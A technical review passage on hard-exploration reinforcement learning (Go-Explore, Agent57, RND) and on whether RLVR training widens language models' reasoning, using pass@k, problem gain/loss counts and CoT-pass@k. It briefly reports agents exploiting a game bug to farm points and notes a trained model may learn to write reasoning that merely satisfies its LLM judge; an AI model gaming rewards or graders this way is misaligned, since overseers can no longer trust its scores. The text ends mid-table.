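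Every cell always has some chance of being selected, which prevents detachment, and loading a saved game involves no random actions, which prevents derailment. The search uses no neural network, but Ecoffet and colleagues found in 2019 that it finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs within 1.2 billion frames. In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring route exploited a little-known bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. The researchers discarded these routes before the next phase.

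### The backward algorithm

The search produces a list of button presses that works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. A second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network to achieve the same result from the screen while sticky actions disturb its play. Go-Explore uses the backward algorithm for this phase, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn from a single human demonstration.

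The demonstrator scored 71,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that could rewind the game to correct mistakes. Training begins near the end of the recording, where the agent has only a short stretch left to play. Once at least 20% of its attempts score as many points as the demonstration did from there, the starting point moves slightly earlier. In the first room, for example, the agent would start one jump away from the key, then on the ladder below, then in front of the skull, and finally at the normal starting position. The agent earns reward for scoring points, not for copying the demonstrator's moves.

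This removes most of the exploration, because at each stage the agent only has to discover a few moves before it reaches a stretch it already knows. On the cliff walk with N states, the time to learn falls from on the order of 2^N steps to on the order of N². For 20 states, it falls from about a million steps to about 400.

After 50 billion frames of training, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500. It beat the demonstration by picking up extra diamonds, and it also used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. But its average score fell to about 10,000 when Salimans and Chen tested it with sticky actions, and they couldn't find settings that worked for Gravitar or Pitfall.

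In Go-Explore, the search supplies the demonstrations, so producing more of them takes only computing time. Ecoffet and colleagues reported that training on one demonstration succeeded in only 40% of attempts, while all five attempts with ten demonstrations succeeded. The trained network can also outscore the routes it learned from. In the 2021 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the search averaged 24,758 points and the final networks averaged 43,791. One reason is that the network can follow the best of ten routes, and another is that reinforcement learning is better than random search at making small improvements. Training the network, the second phase, took 10 billion frames, compared with 2 billion for each search.

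### Scores with and without domain knowledge

Shrinking the screen requires no knowledge of a particular game. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells built from features chosen by hand. For Pitfall, these were the room and the character's position. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level, the keys the character held, and the rooms where it had found them. Small hand-written programs extracted this information from the screen during the search, but the final network received only the screen as input. The table gives average scores under sticky actions from Ecoffet and colleagues, along with human averages.

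| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screen | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

With the shrunken screen, Go-Explore nearly quadrupled the previous best score on Montezuma's Revenge and narrowly passed the human average on Pitfall. It also exceeded the human average on nine other games that were hard to explore or still unsolved. Without domain knowledge, the 2019 version had found no reward on Pitfall. It got stuck after about 22 of the 255 rooms, probably because many places look almost identical but call for different actions, and the archive treated them as one.

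The hand-chosen features multiplied the score by about 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 on Pitfall. The Montezuma's Revenge score exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million points. A cap of 400,000 frames per game was the main limit on that score, and without the cap one agent frequently scored over 40 million.

The features also helped with saving keys, a problem RND had failed to solve. The description of a cell includes the keys the player holds, as in the Never Give Up experiment that counted keys, so the archive keeps a cell with two saved keys even if a player without keys has more points. The selection rule for Montezuma's Revenge also favoured the cell with the most keys at each location, and cut a cell's weight tenfold for each level it lay below the highest one reached. In the 2019 experiments, the search with hand-chosen features needed an average of 58 million frames to finish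 the first level, compared with 640 million in the successful runs without them. Because people had designed the search to treat keys and levels as important, the scores in the last row are weaker evidence about exploration without human help than the score of 43,791.

### A count bonus on the same cells

A test with a simulated robot arm comes closer to isolating the benefit of returning to known states. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, the learning algorithm used with RND, found no reward in a billion frames.

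Ecoffet and colleagues then gave PPO a count bonus of 1/√n based on the same hand-chosen cells that Go-Explore used. The cells recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, and the state of the doors and latches. Go-Explore's search found successful routes for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and its second phase produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. The PPO agent had discovered only a fraction of the cells after a billion frames, and it still had no reward after two billion.

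The visit counts suggest derailment, in which the agent struggles to return to a state it has already found. In all 20 bonus runs that the researchers analysed, the agent discovered how to close both fingers around the object. But in 18 of them, it did this less than a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, although grasping carried one of the highest bonuses available.

Both methods used the same hand-chosen features, so the features can't explain the difference. The saved simulator states could, because only Go-Explore was able to load them. The experiment therefore shows the value of returning to a state by reset, but not how much an agent would gain if it had to get back there through its own actions.

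### Returning without a reset

One of the main objections to Go-Explore was that it needed resets. A physical robot can't jump back to an earlier state, and the researchers who set the usual rules for Atari experiments had not expected an agent to do so. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most robot learning already takes place in simulators, and that how an agent finds a solution there matters little if the final policy is reliable.

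Search in a deterministic simulator can also find solutions that no policy could repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. The search saves its progress after each lucky step between the cars and eventually gets across. Because this route is shorter than the one over the bridge, it replaces the bridge route in the archive. Robustification then fails because the traffic is different each time.

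Another weakness is that the search learns no skills. It may need thousands of random attempts to get past a skull, and it has to start from scratch at the next one.

Policy-based Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses these problems by training a network during the search. The network receives the screen and the next cell on a stored route, and earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches before the last and 3 for the last one. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, its actions gradually become more random. At the end of the route, the agent either takes random actions or keeps using the network, with equal probability. If it keeps using the network, it can direct it towards a neighbouring cell that is not yet in the archive. Because the agent follows every route under sticky actions, it is unlikely to learn one that depends on luck.

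This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Over the course of training, the network discovered about four times as many new cells as random actions did. The two did equally well at the start, which is consistent with the advantage coming from learned skills.

The policy-based version scored far higher than the novelty-bonus agents on Montezuma's Revenge and slightly higher than Agent57's 18,756 on Pitfall, so remembering states and returning to them can work without resets. With similar features, the reset-based version scored about 18 times as high on Montezuma's Revenge and about 5 times as high on Pitfall, although the policy-based version's scores were still rising when training stopped. The objection about human knowledge still applies, because Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policy-based version only with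 hand-chosen cells. Badia and colleagues had already grouped the 2019 Go-Explore with methods that use such knowledge to sidestep the exploration problem. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, extend the criticism to the shrunken screen, which they consider highly specific to Atari.

### The dispute with Agent57

Agent57 and the 2021 version of Go-Explore passed human performance on the remaining Atari games at about the same time, but the two groups tested their agents under different rules. Agent57 played without sticky actions. The randomness in its games came from "no-ops", a random number of up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game, after which the game is deterministic. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that an agent can partly memorise such a game, and that Agent57's results do not count by the accepted standard for Atari. They tested Go-Explore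 with both no-ops and sticky actions.

| Game | Go-Explore, shrunken screen | Agent57 | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 197,376 | 61,508 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 260 | 251 | 161 |
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 412,848 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 19,214 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 9,352 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 18,756 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 79,717 | 69,571 |
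| Skiing | −3,660 | −4,203 | −4,337 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 44,200 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 2,628 | 1,188 |

Go-Explore scored higher on seven of the eleven games, even though its test was harder because it used sticky actions. These can lower scores greatly. Salimans and Chen's agent fell from 74,500 to about 10,000 with them. The groups also calculated final scores differently. Badia and colleagues reported the highest average reached during training, which favours lucky peaks, while Ecoffet and colleagues retested their best network on 1,000 new games.

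However, Go-Explore searched under easier conditions, using a deterministic game and saved states, while Agent57 relied on neither. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained final networks for only these eleven games, whereas Agent57 learned all 57 with one procedure. For the other 44 games in their collection, Ecoffet and colleagues showed that the search found routes with superhuman scores, and noted that existing algorithms could already play those games well.

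Later results suggest that Agent57's approach did not depend on the easier test. Kapturowski and colleagues report that its successor, MEME, passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, list MEME's scores with sticky actions as 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 on Pitfall, both above the human benchmark. A novelty bonus can therefore reach that benchmark under the stricter rules. But the benchmark is low for Montezuma's Revenge, where human experts average about 34,900, and MEME still scored far below Go-Explore on that game.

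### Recognising states and judging novelty

Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty, keeps Go-Explore's resets but doesn't use cells. It runs 128 copies of an Atari game in four groups. Each copy plays a short burst of mostly repeated random actions. If a copy loses a life, the program moves it to the position of the surviving copy in its group with the most points. The program breaks ties, which are common early on, by choosing the copy whose screen has the highest RND error. If every copy in a group loses a life, they all return to positions they had saved a few bursts earlier. The backward algorithm then trains a network on the routes found.

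With sticky actions in both phases, the final networks averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall. The Pitfall score matches Go-Explore's with hand-chosen features. The search still needed a measure of novelty, since it failed on Montezuma's Revenge when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error. The standard RND run, which used the same error as a bonus for training a policy, scored 8,152 points. The error appears to be much more effective for choosing where to search next, though the two systems also differ in other ways. The method still used some knowledge of the games, since the search in Pitfall treated any loss of points as a death and ran with the game's timer switched off.

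All the high-scoring versions of Go-Explore need a way to return to a chosen state, either by reset or with a trained policy. They also need a description that lets them recognise a situation when it recurs, and a test of whether a situation is new. In a game with a map, position provides most of the information for both. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) uses Go-Explore to check whether obstacle courses are solvable. It divides the space of game states into bins, or cells, and saves one state in each. It also describes a 2023 variant that learns its own description and returns to states in sparsely visited regions of it. Hand-made cells are still used. *TopoExplore* (2026), a method for choosing where to search, takes its cells for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall from Go-Explore and runs with sticky actions off.

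Language models can easily return to an earlier state, because this only means going back to an earlier stretch of text, as Mhammedi and Cohan point out. Judging whether a state is new is harder, since two differently worded passages may contain the same idea. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares several methods based on Go-Explore for text-based adventure games. In some of them, a language model picks the state to return to, but the test of whether a state is new still depends on the game.

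## What large-sample tests show about trained and base models

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a language model, the trained model should lose its lead over the base model once both get enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model and plotting pass@k against k. Most later work on the question either repeats their test or disputes what it measures.

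### Where the curves cross

Most of the trained models came from other groups' published training runs. Yue and colleagues compared each trained model with the model its training started from.

| Task | Starting models | Training runs | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
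| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. In mathematics, reinforcement learning started from the pretrained model. For code and images, it started from models with some further training, because open-source projects have had little success without that step.

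Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. This handicaps the base models, which often respond with badly formatted or meaningless text. With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better, as expected. But the base models' scores rose faster with more samples, and they overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but also finished behind it. The results on code and on problems with images followed the same pattern.

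A model can become more accurate and yet solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@128 is practically 100%. If training raises the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to 0, pass@1 climbs to 45% while pass@128 drops to 50%. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this on Minerva. After training, the 7B model had more problems with success rates near 100% and fewer with rates of 10% or 20%, but it also had more problems it never solved.

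### How the loss grows during training

Published models differ in their data and settings, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate an answer's advantage. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept 821 others for testing. Every update used eight answers to each of 128 prompts.

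| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

These figures do not show a general loss of coverage. On the Omni-MATH test, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ match or slightly beat the base model at k = 256, and on MATH500 all six algorithms do. The leads are small, ranging from one problem to six, since one problem is worth 0.12 points on the Omni-MATH test and 0.2 on MATH500. GRPO more than doubles pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test but solves about seven fewer problems than the base model at k = 256.

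The GRPO row describes the model after 150 training steps. The picture changed when training continued.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test, pass@1 | Test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

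Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems. The model became more reliable on problems it had practised, with little benefit elsewhere. Over the same period, test pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Most of the loss in coverage came during this stage.

Two other groups saw much the same. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, applied the DAPO method to a 1.5B model. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0 to 86.5 in the first 120 steps and then to 79.7 by step 300. On AIME 2025 it rose from 70.0 to 73.3 before falling to 66.7, though each of these changes is only one or two problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. From the fifth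 pass to the twentieth, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench went from 37.3 to 37.7, while its average pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6. The base model's average pass@256 was 79.7, so the loss had begun by the fifth pass.

Yue and colleagues also used pass@256 to measure how well the algorithms sharpen. Their sampling-efficiency gap is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A trained model that always solved every problem its base model could solve in 256 tries would have a gap of zero. Based on the scores in the first table, the gap on the Omni-MATH test ranges from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax (the paper's text gives a narrower range). Longer GRPO training reduced the gap to 24.7 points on the training problems but only to 40.8 on the test. So even if reinforcement learning could only sharpen, these runs stopped far short of that limit on new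 problems. The gap probably overstates the room for improvement, since some of the base model's successes at k = 256 are lucky guesses.

### Problems gained and lost

If a model starts solving ten problems after training but stops solving ten others, its pass@k score stays the same, so it helps to compare which problems each model solves. In Yue and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. For LiveCodeBench, they listed the results for problems 400 to 450. The model solved 23 of these before reinforcement learning and 20 after, with 19 in common, so it gained one problem and lost four.

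Wu and colleagues extended this bookkeeping to thousands of problems. They define a model's empirical support as the set of correct answers to which it gives more than some small probability ε. Two different derivations of the same answer count as one. In practice, an answer is in the support if it appears at least once in k samples. Comparing the base and trained models gives four counts: P answers that both find, E that only the trained model finds, S that only the base model finds, and O that neither finds. Shrinkage is the loss of the S answers, and two ratios describe the rest:

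retention = P / (P + S)

discovery = E / (P + E)

Retention is the share of the base model's answers that the trained model still finds. Discovery is the share of the trained model's answers that the base model did not find.

| Trained model | Both (P) | Gained (E) | Lost (S) | Neither (O) | Retention | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
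| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

All six models lost more answers than they gained. ProRL's result is especially important because its developers designed the method for long training and reported that it expanded what the model could solve. Only 9 of its 48 gains were in mathematics, and the rest were in areas such as science questions and code.

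The 7B and 14B models lost less than ProRL, but the table can't show that size is the reason. These models also had different training, and their base models already solved nearly every problem on several of the benchmarks.

OLMo-2 1B is the exception, with a high discovery rate of 0.10. But Wu and colleagues gave it only 256 samples per problem, compared with 4,096 or 8,192 for the other models' mathematics problems. They calculate that if an answer fails to appear in k samples, its probability is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. That bound is 0.037% for 8,192 samples and 1.2% for 256. An OLMo "discovery" may therefore be an answer that the base model gives once in a few hundred tries. With the larger samples used for the other models, such an answer would probably have been counted as already in the base model's support. The high discovery rate is therefore weak evidence that OLMo learned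 anything the others did not.

Chance also affects these counts. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 tries on average has only a 63% chance of solving it in any particular batch of 8,192, so two batches from the same model would show some false gains and losses. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

Formatting is a more one-sided source of error, because strict marking makes the base model look weaker than it is and can make training seem to teach more mathematics than it did. On a set of puzzles used in ProRL training, the base model often gave the right answer in the wrong form. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and the marking program to accept such answers, but they still attribute some of the remaining gains to models learning the required format. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that base models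 scored higher on every benchmark when any boxed answer in the text could count.

### Perplexity

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the trained model solves no new problems. They argue that the reasoning it uses was already present in the base model. Their test uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | the text before it))

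T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. They sampled 16 answers each from the 7B base model and its trained version on two AIME problems, and measured the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they resembled text that the base model readily produces.

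The perplexity test used only two problems, and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, it can hide one decisive step. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If the one token that introduces the key idea instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, yet the base model would almost never write that answer. The test shows that the trained model's style is likely under the base model, but it can't rule out that success depends on a few steps the base model is unlikely to take.

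### Distillation as the contrast

In distillation, a model learns to reproduce answers written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built on it: Oat-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. The researchers conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, gives a model new reasoning patterns.

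The two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating it by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem collection, one with DAPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. They then gave each model 256 attempts at each problem.

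| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 | Fine-tuning | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

Across the six benchmarks, fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. DAPO still scored higher on the first attempt in some cases, such as 85.0 against 78.2 on MATH500.

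The same network can therefore learn to solve problems beyond the base model's coverage when it is fine-tuned on solutions from another model. This fits the idea of an exploration ceiling, because the network no longer has to sample the successes itself. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never find new solutions. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in Yue and colleagues' comparison, was itself trained by reinforcement learning, starting from a far larger model.

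### Guessed answers and CoT-pass@k

In mathematics, the checker grades only the final answer, which the base model may reach by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@1024 on AIME therefore need not indicate any mathematical ability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-32B. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square, then misplaced the point where the diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

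Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-pass@k to exclude such cases. An attempt counts as a success only if the answer and the reasoning written before it, called the chain of thought (CoT), are both correct. The formula is the usual pass@k estimate, with only these successes counted. Because there were too many solutions for people to read, an 8B language model from DeepSeek judged each one three times. They report results under three rules, which require approval in at least one, a majority, or all three of these judgments.

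They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version of it trained with DAPO. The base model caught up in ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to k = 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised its solutions. The base model still caught up on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

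They also explain how a reward for answers alone could favour sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and that the model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under GRPO, a correctly reasoned attempt has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, and a badly reasoned one has about −0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards sound reasoning on average, although it still rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Late in their own DAPO run, when the model nearly always answered its training questions correctly, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of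 the correct answers to a typical question.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and checked for it by hand. They took the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%, read the successful answers, and counted how many problems had at least one valid derivation.

| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
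| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of the 30. They left one ambiguous base-model case out of the count. They also point out that the curves cross on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

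Whether a solution counts as valid depends on how strict the reader is. One of the two base-model answers that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning counts people who own four kinds of object. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. A lenient reader would accept this solution because its method is sound. The instructions to Wen and colleagues' judge listed calculation errors as faults even when the final answer was right.

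The judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution, so Wen and colleagues asked it three times. They inspected a number of the rejected solutions by hand and agreed with the judge, but they acknowledge that the trained model may only have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. The two groups' checks don't directly contradict each other, because Yue and colleagues examined a handful of problems with a 7B model, while Wen and colleagues found their gap with a 32B model on two small competitions. CoT-pass@k gives good reason to distrust the AIME curves at large k, but it does not remove the crossing on the other mathematics benchmarks and does not apply to code.

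The evidence on code conflicts. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a lead over the distilled model it was trained from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, up to k = 1,024. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same model, also kept a lead on version 6, where the difference came only from medium and hard problems. Wu and colleagues tested the same models with 2,048 samples and found no lead. On version 6, the starting model solved 64.1% of problems, AceReason 63.4% and Skywork 62.6%. Their test had only 131 problems from that version, so the trained models solved about one or two fewer problems than the starting model. The lead may disappear just beyond 1,024 samples, or the two groups may have used different problems or settings.

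### What a sampling budget can establish

Wu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples can't reach an answer whose probability under the base model is exactly zero. But language models never assign an answer zero probability, so any practical limit depends on the sampling budget. Yue and colleagues defend their budgets of 128 or 1,024 samples as small enough to be realistic. With 8,192 samples, Wu and colleagues can detect much rarer answers. A standard training run samples only 8 or 16 answers per prompt in each round, so it would seldom encounter most of these.

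Trained models tend to have lower entropy, meaning they concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, and this alone might put them at a disadvantage when varied answers help. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Training with 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 also helped a little but didn't stop the base model from overtaking the trained one at large k, though that run was short.

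### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments on mathematics mostly reproduce the result. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' runs, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH500 from 64.5 to 77.5 and lowered pass@256 from 96.2 to 93.0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR produced limited gains at k = 256 and sometimes losses. Two theoretical papers address the causes and size of the reversal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems that the base model rarely solves, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats lower pass@k as a trade-off for higher pass@1.

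Chen, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless dispute the conclusion that training adds nothing. They found that a noticeable share of the problems their base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. The total number of solvable problems fell because the model became unable to solve a larger number of others. Wu and colleagues also counted a few gains. Some of the gains are probably not new abilities, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

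The clearest reported reversal comes from agent tasks, where a model acts in several steps and receives the results. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. They then allowed 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. Some questions were "independent", meaning they needed two separate searches, while others were "sequential", meaning the second query depended on the first result, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director.

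| Questions (100 of each) | Base model solves | Trained model solves | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Sequential searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the sequential questions, the trained model was slightly worse than the base model with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It caught up at about four attempts and had its largest lead at 64, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. A model fine-tuned on written expert searches for the same 200 questions solved 73, fewer than the base model, so imitation does not always widen coverage either. Its searches had become much less varied, with about 15 different sequences per question compared with 40 for the base model.

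The evidence for the reversal is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Six mathematics problems were also solved by only one of the two models, even though training did not include mathematics, which gives a further idea of the noise. Because training did not include mathematics, these results are also weak evidence of how RLVR affects mathematical ability. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But 64 attempts can miss answers that the base model gives in 4% of attempts, and in the mathematics tests base models often needed hundreds of attempts to catch up. Zhai and colleagues themselves found that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the base model already used.

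None of these tests used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the cost of reinforcement learning, which has kept most open research at that size or below. The 2026 experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues both used models with 7 billion parameters. A comparable test of a leading company's model would require its checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and enough money to sample hundreds of long answers from each.

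## Why training rarely finds what the base model rarely samples

A solution that the base model writes once in 1,000 answers has a 64% chance of appearing in a test with 1,024 samples, but only a 1.6% chance in a training group of 16. The next table applies the pass@k formula to groups of different sizes.

| Chance of the solution per answer | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
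| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.05% |

Larger groups raise the chance of finding a rare solution only by drawing more samples. If the model samples a solution once in a thousand answers, 512 answers have a 40% chance of including it, whether the trainer draws them in one group or in groups of 16 over 32 visits to the problem, as long as the model's odds stay the same. A larger group also weakens the update from a single success. If exactly one answer is correct, the multiplier on GRPO's update is 0.24 for a group of 16 but only 0.04 for a group of 512.

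The odds per step look worse in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play gets the first key about once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room about once in a few million. But the standard RND run lasted about 490 million steps (30,000 rounds of 128 steps in 128 copies of the game), enough for random play to get the key roughly a thousand times and leave the room roughly a hundred times. Burda and colleagues therefore remark that early agents' failure to leave the first room was not necessarily a failure of exploration.

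A game step takes so little compute that an agent can try enough of them to succeed by luck. A language model has to use billions of weights to generate each token. If answers average 5,000 tokens, a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts takes an average of 5 million tokens per success. A problem it solves once in a million attempts takes 5 billion, about ten times the number of steps in the whole RND run.

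### How updates favour common solutions

When a rare solution does appear, training may still do little for it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, derive a formula that shows why. Suppose that a problem allows several approaches. Let q_b be the chance that the model starts approach b, μ_b the chance that it then reaches a right answer, and μ̄ the average success rate over all its attempts. Each approach has an adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into the probabilities q_b. On average, one update changes the score of approach b in proportion to

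q_b × (μ_b − μ̄)

The first factor makes the change proportional to how often the model already uses the approach. The second favours approaches that work better than average. The next table applies the formula to three approaches, using invented figures.

| Approach | Share of attempts | Success rate | Change in score | Effect on share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | +0.091 | rises |
| B | 1% | 90% | +0.006 | falls slightly |
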